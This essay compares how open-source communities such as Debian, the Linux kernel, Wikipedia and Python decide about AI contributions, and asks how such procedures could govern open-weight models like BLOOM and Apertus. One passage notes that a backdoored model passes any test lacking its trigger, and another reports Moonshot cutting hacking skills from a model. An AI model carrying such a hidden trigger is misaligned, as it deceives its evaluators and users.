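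Nathan Schneider, a media scholar, thinks online communities rely too heavily on exit, the option to leave. He calls their usual form of government "implicit feudalism" because the software behind most forums and chat groups gives the founder complete power over the group, including the power to remove members, and gives members no way to vote the founder out. He sees the same pattern in the free software custom of a "benevolent dictator for life". With Seth Frey, Schneider also distinguished two kinds of voice. Affective voice lets members express a feeling, while effective voice has a binding result through a process that everyone knows in advance. A Debian developer who finds five seconders has effective voice. Anyone may object on the Linux kernel mailing lists, but nothing obliges Linus Torvalds to act on an objection.

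### The recommendations Torvalds rejected

Torvalds told opponents of AI to fork the kernel or walk away in a dispute that began with recommendations from outside the project. In June 2026 the Software Freedom Conservancy, the charity whose policy fellow Bradley Kuhn had criticised the OSI's definition, published 14 recommendations on AI. According to Software Freedom Conservancy (2026), a committee drafted them after public listening sessions. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds To Critics of AI Coding On Linux* reports that a participant in the kernel's argument over Sashiko, the AI review tool, quoted two of them. One is that the community should "support, not just tolerate" people who reject LLMs, and the other is that every contributor deserves self-determination about using them.

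Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* does not oppose AI overall. The Conservancy backs project leaders who ban AI contributions, but asks projects not to shun people who use the tools. It accepts proprietary models as an "appropriate strategic compromise" where they greatly speed up work on free software, and condemns employers who order their staff to use AI. It also regards full disclosure as a moral duty, and wants the model, its version and a description of its help recorded in the project's permanent history. The kernel project dropped a weaker version of that requirement three months after the argument.

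The Conservancy presents these recommendations as best practice and does not claim that they bind anyone. Torvalds still rejected them as a description of the kernel's position. The two differ on one point, how to treat people who refuse to use AI. Torvalds was willing to tolerate them, since nobody has to use it, but would ignore their attempts to persuade others, while the Conservancy wanted projects to side with them.

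### "Fork it" as an argument

Torvalds's message can be set out in six steps:

1. The kernel project exists to produce good technology, and its social side is a welcome by-product.
2. The project should therefore decide mainly on technical merit.
3. AI tools are useful for kernel work.
4. The project doesn't force anyone to use them.
5. Anyone who still objects can fork the kernel or leave.
6. The project therefore has no reason to change its rules for people who object on other grounds.

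Laurent Pinchart continued to object. According to a reader's comment on Slashdot, Torvalds replied, "If you don't have technical reasons, you don't have reasons," and told Pinchart to keep ethics in his personal life.

The third step is well supported, and Torvalds is a credible witness for it because he used to doubt it. In October 2024 he described AI as "90 percent marketing", according to It's FOSS's *Linus Torvalds Spent Years Dismissing AI, Only to Vouch for It*. In July 2026 he admitted that his estimate of a tenfold productivity gain had been a guess, and that it could take hours to find out that an AI tool had invented a bug. Drew DeVault, whose essay on AI in Linux appeared nine days after Torvalds's message, was willing to believe that Sashiko's reviews contain good insights, but he objected to other steps.

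DeVault called the offer of a fork disingenuous. Linux is the largest software project in the world, and a breakaway group would need the money, people and accumulated knowledge to maintain even a fraction of it while the original changed rapidly. The kernel's developers have also deliberately made independent maintenance hard by reserving some internal functions for code under the kernel's own licence and by continually changing the internal interfaces that outside code would depend on. DeVault concluded that people are right to petition the project before attempting the impossible.

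DeVault also denied that the project decides on technical merit alone. Its licence, version 2 of the GNU General Public License, obliges companies that distribute a modified kernel to share their changes, and DeVault considers it political to use a licence to influence how others behave. When the Free Software Foundation published version 3, Torvalds objected partly on moral grounds. More recently, Torvalds judged bcachefs, a file system that DeVault considers technically excellent, by how its development fitted in with everyone else's. DeVault argued that if ethics and politics counted in those decisions, Torvalds can't rule them out when they weigh against AI. DeVault's concerns were the price of computer hardware, which AI companies are driving up, and the energy that data centres use while heat waves in India exceed 50°C.

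The best answer to DeVault is to accept that the kernel involves politics, but to limit them to the terms on which people share its code and work together, which any project has to settle. The licence and the bcachefs dispute were both about those terms, while climate policy and the price of memory chips are not. Thousands of developers and many rival companies can cooperate on the kernel partly because they don't have to agree about anything else. Torvalds's best-known complaint about version 3 of the licence fits this distinction, because he thought a software licence shouldn't dictate how companies design their hardware.

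The possibility of a fork is a limited check on a project's leader. In Karl Fogel's account, it keeps the leader from upsetting most of the maintainers at once, because together they could continue the project elsewhere.

This argument defends Torvalds's authority well but is a poor reply to Pinchart. Opponents of AI who are too few to maintain a fork can only leave, so the fifth step doesn't help them. The fourth step is also weaker than it looks, because people who refuse AI may still have to answer Sashiko's reviews, and the tool's maintainers put its false-alarm rate at no more than about 20%. Developers whose employers require AI tools have even less choice, as Lyude Paul pointed out in the message Corbet highlighted. Maintainers could resolve much of the complaint by screening the reviews first, as the networking maintainers tried to do, but few have time.

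### Can fewer than fifty editors bind Wikipedia?

English Wikipedia's ban on LLM-written articles had the opposite problem, since everyone could take part in the decision but almost nobody did. Of the 42 or 46 editors who gave a view, all but two were in favour. A comment under Tony1 (2014), in *Media Viewer*, estimated that about 3,000 people made more than 100 edits a month there. If that is still roughly right, under 2% of the busiest editors made a rule for the rest. The ban would have failed Debian's quorum, which requires 49 supporters in a community of about a thousand.

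The vote is weak evidence of what thousands of absent editors thought, because the voters chose themselves and the people who regularly remove chatbot text had the most reason to vote. If the voters had been a random sample, such a lopsided result would make it almost certain that most of Wikipedia's editors agreed.

Wikipedia's consensus policy, as it stood in May 2024, addresses this difficulty by treating agreement as provisional. An edit is presumed to have consensus until somebody disputes it, and a limited group of editors can't override the consensus of the wider community. On this view, a decision made by a few editors binds everyone for as long as the wider community leaves it in place, as it has since March. When editors returned to the subject in August, they made the ban easier to enforce, which is better evidence of acceptance than the original count.

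Silence is good evidence of agreement only if absent editors knew about the rule and could have reopened the discussion. The policy makes reopening it harder when they are most likely to notice the rule, because editors who try to change a recent consensus may be accused of disruption. Someone who first hears of the rule when another editor deletes their article has missed the discussion and may have to wait for the next one.

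A large turnout doesn't end such arguments either. In August 2014, German Wikipedia's editors voted 664 to 103 against a power that the Wikimedia Foundation had given its staff. The number of voters nearly matched the number of editors who made over 100 edits a month on that edition. An editor commenting on Tony1's article dismissed the turnout as the product of an unprecedented advertising campaign. Another replied that the Foundation had earlier disregarded an ordinary vote because too few people had heard of it. People who dislike a result can nearly always find fault with the electorate, so it helps to set the rules on notice and turnout before anyone knows the result.

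### Who stopped the AI summaries?

The Wikimedia Foundation runs Wikipedia's servers and pays for much of its software, while volunteers write the articles. In June 2025 the Foundation announced a two-week test of AI-written summaries at the top of some articles. The test would cover about 10% of visitors to the mobile site, who would see a summary only if they asked for it. The Foundation had generated the summaries with Aya, an open-weight model from Cohere.

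404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* reports that one editor begged the Wikimedia Foundation not to test AI-generated summaries anywhere, predicting "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation. Engadget's *Wikipedia cancels plan to test AI summaries after editors skewer the idea* also reports a complaint about the process. The Foundation had claimed that the idea was already discussed, but an editor who followed the link found a discussion with one participant, a Foundation employee. The Foundation canceled the test before it began, although the first reports described it as already running.

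Only the Foundation had the authority to do that. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, decisions by the Foundation's board and staff take precedence over editors' consensus, and software developers may add features that editors oppose. Volunteers could voice objections but had no formal veto.

An earlier dispute began in 2014, when the Wikimedia Foundation enabled Media Viewer, a new way of displaying images, and German Wikipedia's editors voted to make it optional. After an administrator disabled it in the site's code, the Foundation created "superprotect", a page lock that volunteer administrators couldn't remove. Gil (2015) acknowledges in the Foundation's own account, *WMF product development process*, that staff used the lock against the consensus expressed in a request for comment. Lila Tretikov, then the executive director, insisted that the Foundation must be able to make the final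 decision on changes that affect all users.

The Foundation prevailed technically but failed to win community support for superprotect. Pete Forsyth, a former employee, wrote a protest letter that more than a thousand people signed. In June 2015 candidates who opposed superprotect unseated all three community-elected trustees, and the Foundation removed it that November. By then Tretikov wanted to reverse what she called a "precedent of mistrust". Forsyth wrote about the removal as a campaigner in The Signpost's *As one thousand of us requested, Superprotect has been removed* (2015), but he declined to call it a victory. The Foundation had given up the lock without clearly accepting that each Wikipedia could decide such matters for itself.

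The Foundation didn't mention this precedent when it halted the summaries. Its spokesperson described the episode as normal consultation, in which volunteers' comments sometimes change a plan. That may be partly true, since the Foundation lost very little by dropping a two-week test. The design of the feature probably mattered more. The test was meant partly to work out how volunteers would moderate the summaries, so the Foundation could not have run the feature properly without the people who had just rejected it. Editors can also withdraw their work. In May 2026, after the Foundation disbanded a team that built tools for editors, hundreds of editors pledged to stop editing if the Foundation's staff, who were trying to form a union, called a strike.

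The Wikimedia Foundation promised not to bring summaries to Wikipedia without involving editors, but did not rule out trying again. It conceded the complaint about process, where its case was weakest, but still held that many readers need simpler text.

### People with no vote

The Foundation's research had found that those readers wanted a quick overview before starting a full article, but they could neither vote for the summaries nor try them. Readers were also left out in 2014. A German editor commenting on Tony1's article objected that the Foundation claimed to act for a silent majority of users but had never asked them. Another editor answered that Media Viewer was meant for readers, who don't take part in votes but give most of the money.

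Both were right. When the people affected have no vote, others speak for them, usually in ways that support the speakers' own views. Evidence would help more here than letting more people vote. The abandoned test would have shown how many readers opened a summary, though counting errors in the summaries would have needed a separate check. Editors who feared for Wikipedia's reputation could reasonably answer that showing readers a mistake does harm even during a test. A trial with recruited readers on a separate site would have addressed both concerns.

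Newcomers are easier to include because they will become members if they stay. They are also the most likely to break an AI rule without knowing it exists. The Software Freedom Conservancy suggests that even a project with a complete ban should treat an AI-assisted first patch like any other inadequate first attempt, with thanks and a gentle explanation. This gives the newcomer no vote, but it takes little effort, since the reply could be a standard one, and it leaves them willing to try again. Blocking them on the first offence would save maintainers more time, and some overloaded projects will prefer that.

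DeVault's concern extends to people who will never send a patch. A family that pays more for a computer or lives through a hotter summer is affected by AI companies, and very slightly by a project that encourages the use of their products. Some political theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. No mailing list could put that into practice, and kernel development alone must cause only a tiny share of the harm. Members can still raise such effects on other people's behalf, as Holger Levsen did when he raised the climate in a text on Debian's ballot. His text lost, but the voters did decide on it, whereas Torvalds told Pinchart that such reasons didn't count.

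### What the losing side can do next

People on the losing side of a decision may want to complain about how the community reached it, or to try again. The five communities handle complaints and new attempts separately.

| Community | To complain about the process | To try again |
|---|---|---|
| Debian | The Project Secretary rules on disputes about the constitution | Propose a new resolution with five seconders |
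| Linux kernel | No formal route | Send another patch to the same maintainers |
| English Wikipedia | Ask other editors to review the closure | Open a new discussion, but not too soon |
| Python | Go to the council, or try to remove it by a two-thirds vote | Edit the guidelines, or find a sponsor for a PEP |
| IETF | Appeal to the chairs, then upwards as far as the Internet Architecture Board | Submit a new draft |

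A second attempt has a fair chance only if the people judging it might reach a different answer. Debian's next ballot will go to a somewhat different electorate with more experience of AI tools, which is partly why Marc Haber suggested waiting two years. In the kernel, the same people would decide again.

None of these steps would have helped the editor who reported a false accusation in *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?* The editor described seeking a remedy as "bruising" and thought both the English and German rules extreme. Someone treated like that can lose faith in a rule, and knowing that nearly everyone voted for it can't restore that faith.

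### Who has left

Antoine Le Gonidec, who resigned from Debian after the August vote, is the clearest case of a member leaving over an AI rule. Other people leave without a message or never join, both in projects that ban AI and in those that permit it, and nobody can count them.

Le Gonidec's departure fits Hirschman's warning, since the side that wants another vote has lost one of its most willing seconders. If others like him leave, Debian's next ballot may show more agreement than this one even if nobody has changed their mind.

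None of the five communities seems to have split over AI. Debian has split before, over systemd, the program that starts and manages the rest of the system. After its developers voted on systemd in 2014, dissenters founded Devuan, a version of Debian without it. They had to replace only systemd and whatever relied on it. Developers of a Debian without AI-assisted code would have to replace the kernel, Python and much else, or keep old versions and fix every security hole themselves, which is the problem Ansgar raised about Thorsten Glaser's counter-proposal.

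Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, a rival to Wikipedia, in October 2025. It began with roughly 800,000 machine-generated articles, according to The Decoder, which considers the site biased on political subjects. Some of its text is copied directly from Wikipedia, whose licence allows this. xAI had not lost any vote on Wikipedia, and it launched the site months before the English and German bans. But it didn't need to recruit editors, which has always been the hardest part of a fork. AI may therefore make forking easier for people who want more AI, while opponents who leave a project still have to find enough people to do the work by hand.

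## What these procedures can and cannot do for open-weight models

People who leave the Linux kernel project over AI would need many colleagues to maintain a copy without AI, but someone who dislikes an open-weight model can download it, fine-tune it and publish the result. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open LLM projects. One of them, at Meta, estimated that people had fine-tuned and re-uploaded about 60,000 versions of the company's Llama models. A community could not supervise that many copies, so it would have to settle the important questions before releasing a model.

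### How weights differ from source code

Kernel maintainers can read a patch before they accept it, but reviewers can't judge a model by reading its parameters. BLOOM, a model that a large group of volunteers released in 2022, has 176 billion of them, according to *BLOOM* (2022). Reading them at one per second would take more than 5,500 years and still wouldn't show how the model answers a question. Reviewers therefore test a model's behaviour. Tests can find faults but can't prove that none remain, and a model with the kind of backdoor Mo Zhou described to Debian would pass every test that didn't include the trigger.

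Mistakes in a model also cost more to correct than mistakes in code. A maintainer can undo a bad patch in minutes, but developers who want to remove a source completely from a model's training data have to train the model again. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026) reports that training the larger version of Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, took three months on 4,096 GPUs. That is nearly 9 million GPU-hours, or about $18 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

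The threat of a fork therefore gives dissenters some influence over a model's behaviour, which they can change at little expense, but very little over its training data, because few could afford to retrain the model.

Developers can't recall weights once they have published them. Old versions of ordinary software also stay on people's computers, but most users want the repaired version and install it. With a dangerous model, the people most likely to keep it are those who want to misuse it.

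Apertus has a milder form of this problem. People can ask its developers to delete their personal data, but the developers can't remove it from copies of the model that others have already downloaded. *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, quotes their remedy, a file that users should download every six months and use to filter the model's answers. The first version's model card (the developers' published description), *Apertus 70B 2509* on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, states that no filter is available yet.

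Training also gives power to whoever pays for it. Many kernel developers can work on an ordinary computer, but training a large model takes thousands of GPUs for months. The organisation that provides them can set a deadline or withdraw, whatever the members have decided.

### Matching decisions to procedures

A community that wanted to govern a model would have to make five main decisions. No project has tried all these procedures on a model, so the matches in the table are inferences from how projects handled AI contributions.

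| Decision | Procedure that could carry it | Why | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Debian's ranked ballot for the general rule; Wikipedia's discussions for disputed sources | Several rules are defensible, and sources need judging one by one | Members must finish before training starts |
| Intended behaviour | Ranked ballot on complete texts | No test can settle a disagreement about values | It needs a list of voters |
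| Licence | Ranked ballot | Members can choose among a few known licences | Copies already released keep their old licence |
| Release | The IETF's rough consensus on test results, then a vote of an elected council like Python's | One sound warning should outweigh a large majority | Nobody can reverse it |
| Response to misuse | A chief maintainer, as in the kernel, or a small elected council | Reports may be urgent and confidential | It can't reach other people's copies |

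The procedure matters most when a community decides whether to release a model. If a hundred members wanted to publish a model that five testers had shown could carry out a cyberattack, a simple majority vote would approve it. Under Resnick's reading of rough consensus, the hundred would first have to answer the testers' objection, perhaps by showing that the test was faulty or that attackers already have equally good tools. A council could then take the final vote, so that specific people are accountable for the decision. Requiring more than a simple majority would be sensible, since Python's council already needs two-thirds to expel a core developer, and a council can readmit a developer more easily than it can recall a model.

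No procedure removes the conflict over the licence. Debian's guidelines rule out licences that forbid particular uses, so a community that wants its model in Debian can't use the licence to prohibit misuse. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 500 model cards on Hugging Face in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They argue that standard open-source licences suit these models poorly and may make a developer's acceptable-use policy harder to enforce. They want developers to design the model card, use policy and licence together. Restrictions might help against a company with a reputation to protect, but they will do little against a criminal who runs the model privately, where nobody can detect the breach.

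### BLOOM: consensus with a deadline

BigScience, the collaboration that made BLOOM, is probably the closest any project has come to governing a large model as a community. It began in January 2021 with a request for time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and released the model in July 2022. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, describe a decision process much like rough consensus. Before going ahead, participants were supposed to address the concerns of everyone who was directly affected by a decision or had relevant expertise, whereas an IETF working group has to answer an objection from anyone.

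Members wrote an ethical charter in fortnightly meetings and in comments on shared documents, though few took part until there was a first draft. The project adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which left less room to discuss individual points but reached people who had no time for the meetings. *Stronger Together* (2023) describes how the charter's values then influenced the model's licence and technical documentation.

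The supercomputer's schedule limited how long members could argue. Ideally, they would have agreed on rules for handling data, then looked for sources, then prepared the text, but the training date forced them to do much of this at once. When consensus was too slow for a deadline, Hugging Face, the company that hosted the project, often assigned its own resources to solve the problem. Linåker and colleagues add that only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators and that its chief scientific officer had the final say.

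*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which classifies ways of governing AI collectively, rates BLOOM strong on collective choice. That rating fits the charter and the project's 30 working groups, but it fits the final decisions less well, because one company could make them.

BigScience would also have had trouble drawing up a list of voters. More than 1,200 people registered, but Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work from only 365. If everyone registered had voted, people without a traceable contribution would have outnumbered the rest by more than two to one. Limiting the vote to the 365 would have excluded people who gave advice or joined discussions.

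Because the project never became a legal entity, people who worked in industry could join without much oversight from their employers, but the project could not pay contributors or buy data licences. At the end, 24 participants answered a survey, and most of those who suggested changes wanted more steering, more funding or the chance to join earlier.

### Open results, closed decisions

Most open model projects leave the main decisions to a small group. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group with a large online community, welcomes suggestions for its tools for training and testing models. But one of its developers told Linåker and colleagues that "we are the decision makers", because thousands of people depend on those tools and a careless change could break their work. Torvalds could defend his final say in the same way. EleutherAI also lets volunteers lead projects that its staff have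 no time for. The same developer thought BigScience's committees took a lot of work and time, and that such committees seek compromise more than agreement.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), another non-profit, controls its OLMo models, although its partners and donors have some informal influence. Ai2 publishes OLMo's training data and code as well as the weights, so outsiders can check its choices even though they had no part in making them. The developers of Marin, a newer project, make their research public from the start and use pull requests and public code reviews, as software projects do.

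Volunteers often contribute a great deal without deciding much. Members of the Polish SpeakLeash Foundation's community submitted more than 60,000 survey responses about toxic text, but the founders make the critical decisions about training its Bielik models. Linåker and colleagues found that collaboration is generally selective before a model's release and widens afterwards. This order is bad for governance, because most people join after the developers have made irreversible decisions.

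### The Apertus charter

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Three researchers lead the project, according to CSCS (2026), and they train the model on a public supercomputer. So no company can overrule them, but Swiss residents don't vote on their decisions.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe in *Apertus* how they chose to respect websites that refuse AI crawlers. They checked sites' robots.txt files in January 2025 and removed the pages of sites that refused, even from data collected earlier. According to Schlag, this removed 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. No IETF standard required it, which shows that a project can adopt a strict data rule while the AI Preferences group is still arguing about its vocabulary.

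For moral, political and cultural questions, the team wrote the Swiss AI Charter, 11 articles on matters such as preventing harm and keeping humans in control. It then asked 163 Swiss residents whether a chatbot should follow each article, and about 88% of them passed an attention check. Average agreement was 97.3% without neutral answers and about 91% with them. Hernández-Cano and colleagues took this as evidence that the charter captures shared Swiss values.

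The survey shows that people found the articles acceptable, but not that they would have chosen them over a rival charter, since none was offered. People can accept several competing options, as in Debian's vote, where six of the eight would have passed alone. They also agree easily on a principle like preventing harm. Respondents who ranked the articles put collective decision-making and resolving conflicts between values among the less important ones, although these would matter most when people disagree.

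The team had Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rate possible answers from 1 to 9 by how well they followed the charter, without explaining its ratings, and used the ratings in training. A Wikipedia closer has to give reasons that other editors can challenge, but here a model trained by an outside company interpreted the charter and gave only a number. The team tested the model on answers that had deliberately been made worse. This showed that the model could recognise poor answers, but not whether it would settle a hard case as Swiss residents would.

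Hernández-Cano and colleagues planned to open the charter to a "democratized process" with other institutions and communities. In May 2026 Schlag still described the charter as the team's "current view", and he warned on a slide that "whoever trains the model decides its values and refusals". By July it had become the Apertus Charter, according to *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the version 1.5 announcement by Public AI, which runs the model for users outside Switzerland.

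Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus was downloaded more than four million times in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks limit its competitiveness. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without a commercial provider. For such users, control over the system may matter more than having the strongest model.

### Sharing the machines

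A community could depend less on one supercomputer by connecting many smaller machines. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained the 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 this way, using computers on three continents. inference.sh's *Intellect 3 on inference shell* notes that Prime Intellect trained the later INTELLECT-3 on one central cluster of 512 GPUs. At the same speed per chip, that cluster would have needed about two years to train the larger Apertus model.

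By 2026 Prime Intellect was selling training tools as well as publishing models. Intel Capital, an investor, says the company has more than 6,000 customers. In June Prime Intellect announced that it had joined NVIDIA's Nemotron Coalition, which aims to advance open models. Nous Research, another start-up, began building Psyche, its own distributed training network, in 2025. Connecting many people's machines doesn't by itself give those people a say. The company that runs the network will choose the training data unless the owners of the machines get a vote.

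Public institutions could pool their machines instead. EPFL's *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit* describes a meeting in Lausanne where developers discussed a coalition, informally called a "NATO of AI", that would share computing power and testing methods while its members built separate models. Some participants wanted a small core team that could decide quickly, and others stressed a wider network of contributors. The idea is still exploratory. If institutions were the members, the coalition would resemble the W3C more than Debian, and individual volunteers would have no vote.

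### Moonshot decides alone

A company can settle such questions internally. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, and announced this in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears that AI will strengthen hackers.

Moonshot's removal of hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the increase, and the released model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

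Moonshot's model was available immediately through the company's service, but Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out. Moonshot promised to release them by 4 November. Outsiders could then test the model, but it would be too late to change what the company released.

Moonshot acted without a long debate, and it is clear who was responsible. It also reported the skill that remained, which a company seeking only good publicity might have left out. But no one outside Moonshot could argue that 81% was still too high, or that the cut would hamper people who defend computers. A community could have heard both arguments before release, but only by showing many members what the model could do, and a public debate might have told attackers too.

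### Scrutiny, independence and control

Members need a vote mainly when they want to overrule the people in charge. The usual argument for community governance is that more people can examine a model and find its faults. That is a good reason to publish the data and code, which Ai2 and the Apertus team do without asking outsiders to vote.

Independence is a stronger reason for a vote. Schlag argues that AI is becoming critical infrastructure, and that countries that buy it abroad give others control over their data and the model's behaviour. A community with members in many organisations could maintain a model after one sponsor lost interest, but it would also need some control over the model's inputs. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* argues that open weights become a commons only when a community also governs the data, computing power, documentation and energy behind them. By that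 standard, a volunteer group that fine-tunes a company's model controls fairly little.

A model project has no obvious electorate. Debian's voters have maintained packages or done similar work, often for years. Linåker and colleagues cite research finding that people on Hugging Face gather around a new model and soon move on to the next one. Python's core developers can lose their vote after two years of inactivity, which is longer than the year and a half or so that BigScience lasted. Writers whose work is in the training data and people who might be harmed by misuse also have an interest, but many of them will never join a project.

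These procedures can also take longer than the time between model releases. The Apertus team released version 1.5 ten months after the first version, and Public AI expected version 2 in "months, not years". The IETF's AI Preferences group has spent almost two years on one vocabulary. Debian's five weeks of formal discussion and voting would fit into a model's schedule, but only if somebody had already written the options.

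The hardest objection to answer is that developers lack control over a model after its release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a developer's internal controls don't reach the people who fine-tune, host or redeploy a model, and that nobody has settled who is responsible when they modify it to cause harm. Companies have the same problem, so it isn't a reason to prefer Moonshot's way of deciding. But companies are better placed to meet legal duties. The EU's code of practice calls for providers of the riskiest openly licensed models to test them, protect them against intrusion and report serious incidents. An informal group like BigScience would first have to decide who the provider was.

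How much this matters depends on the model. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* draws on a 2024 study that found little evidence that open weights add to the best-known risks of misuse. The study predates models like K3.1 Pro, so it only weakly supports releasing them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing advanced models in tiers and opening them only when there is credible evidence that developers can mitigate the risks. It groups open-source communities with developers and investors, who build and fund AI, and lists AI safety institutes, outside experts and governments separately. A community could follow that division by choosing its model's purpose and values itself and asking outsiders to judge whether the model is safe to release.

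### What could transfer

Some practices from software projects don't depend on controlling a model after its release. No model project has tested them in the form suggested here, so we can only infer whether they would work.

Rules about what a project accepts look the most promising. Debian can decide what goes into its archive without controlling the copies people already have. Distributions and model-sharing sites could require every model to come with safety test results, a clear use policy and a named person to receive reports. Hugging Face held almost two million models in 2025, but 1% of them accounted for 99% of downloads, so reviewers could cover nearly all downloads by checking about 20,000 models. Such a rule would bind uploaders who disagreed with it, though they could still publish elsewhere. Debian's developers could adopt one by ballot, but Hugging Face is a company, so its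 users would need its permission.

A ranked ballot on rival texts written by members would suit a charter like Apertus's. Debian's developers had to agree on one rule for their archive, but users of a model don't all need the same chatbot. Because fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch, a project could publish two versions with different conversational styles. Limits on dangerous abilities would still need a single decision, since attackers would choose the more permissive version.

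Python's limit on how many council members can share an employer could stop a company from controlling a release vote. The limit would also have to cover the supplier of computing power, because a sponsor without a seat can still threaten to stop paying. Members could ask the sponsor to agree in writing, before training starts, not to change the data rules or decide on the release.

A project can't take back published weights the way the kernel project drops rules it has tried, but it can delay publishing them. Hugging Face shared the weights of its SmolLM model with selected start-ups before the public release. A community could do the same with a few testers and still change its mind, as long as none of them leaked the files.
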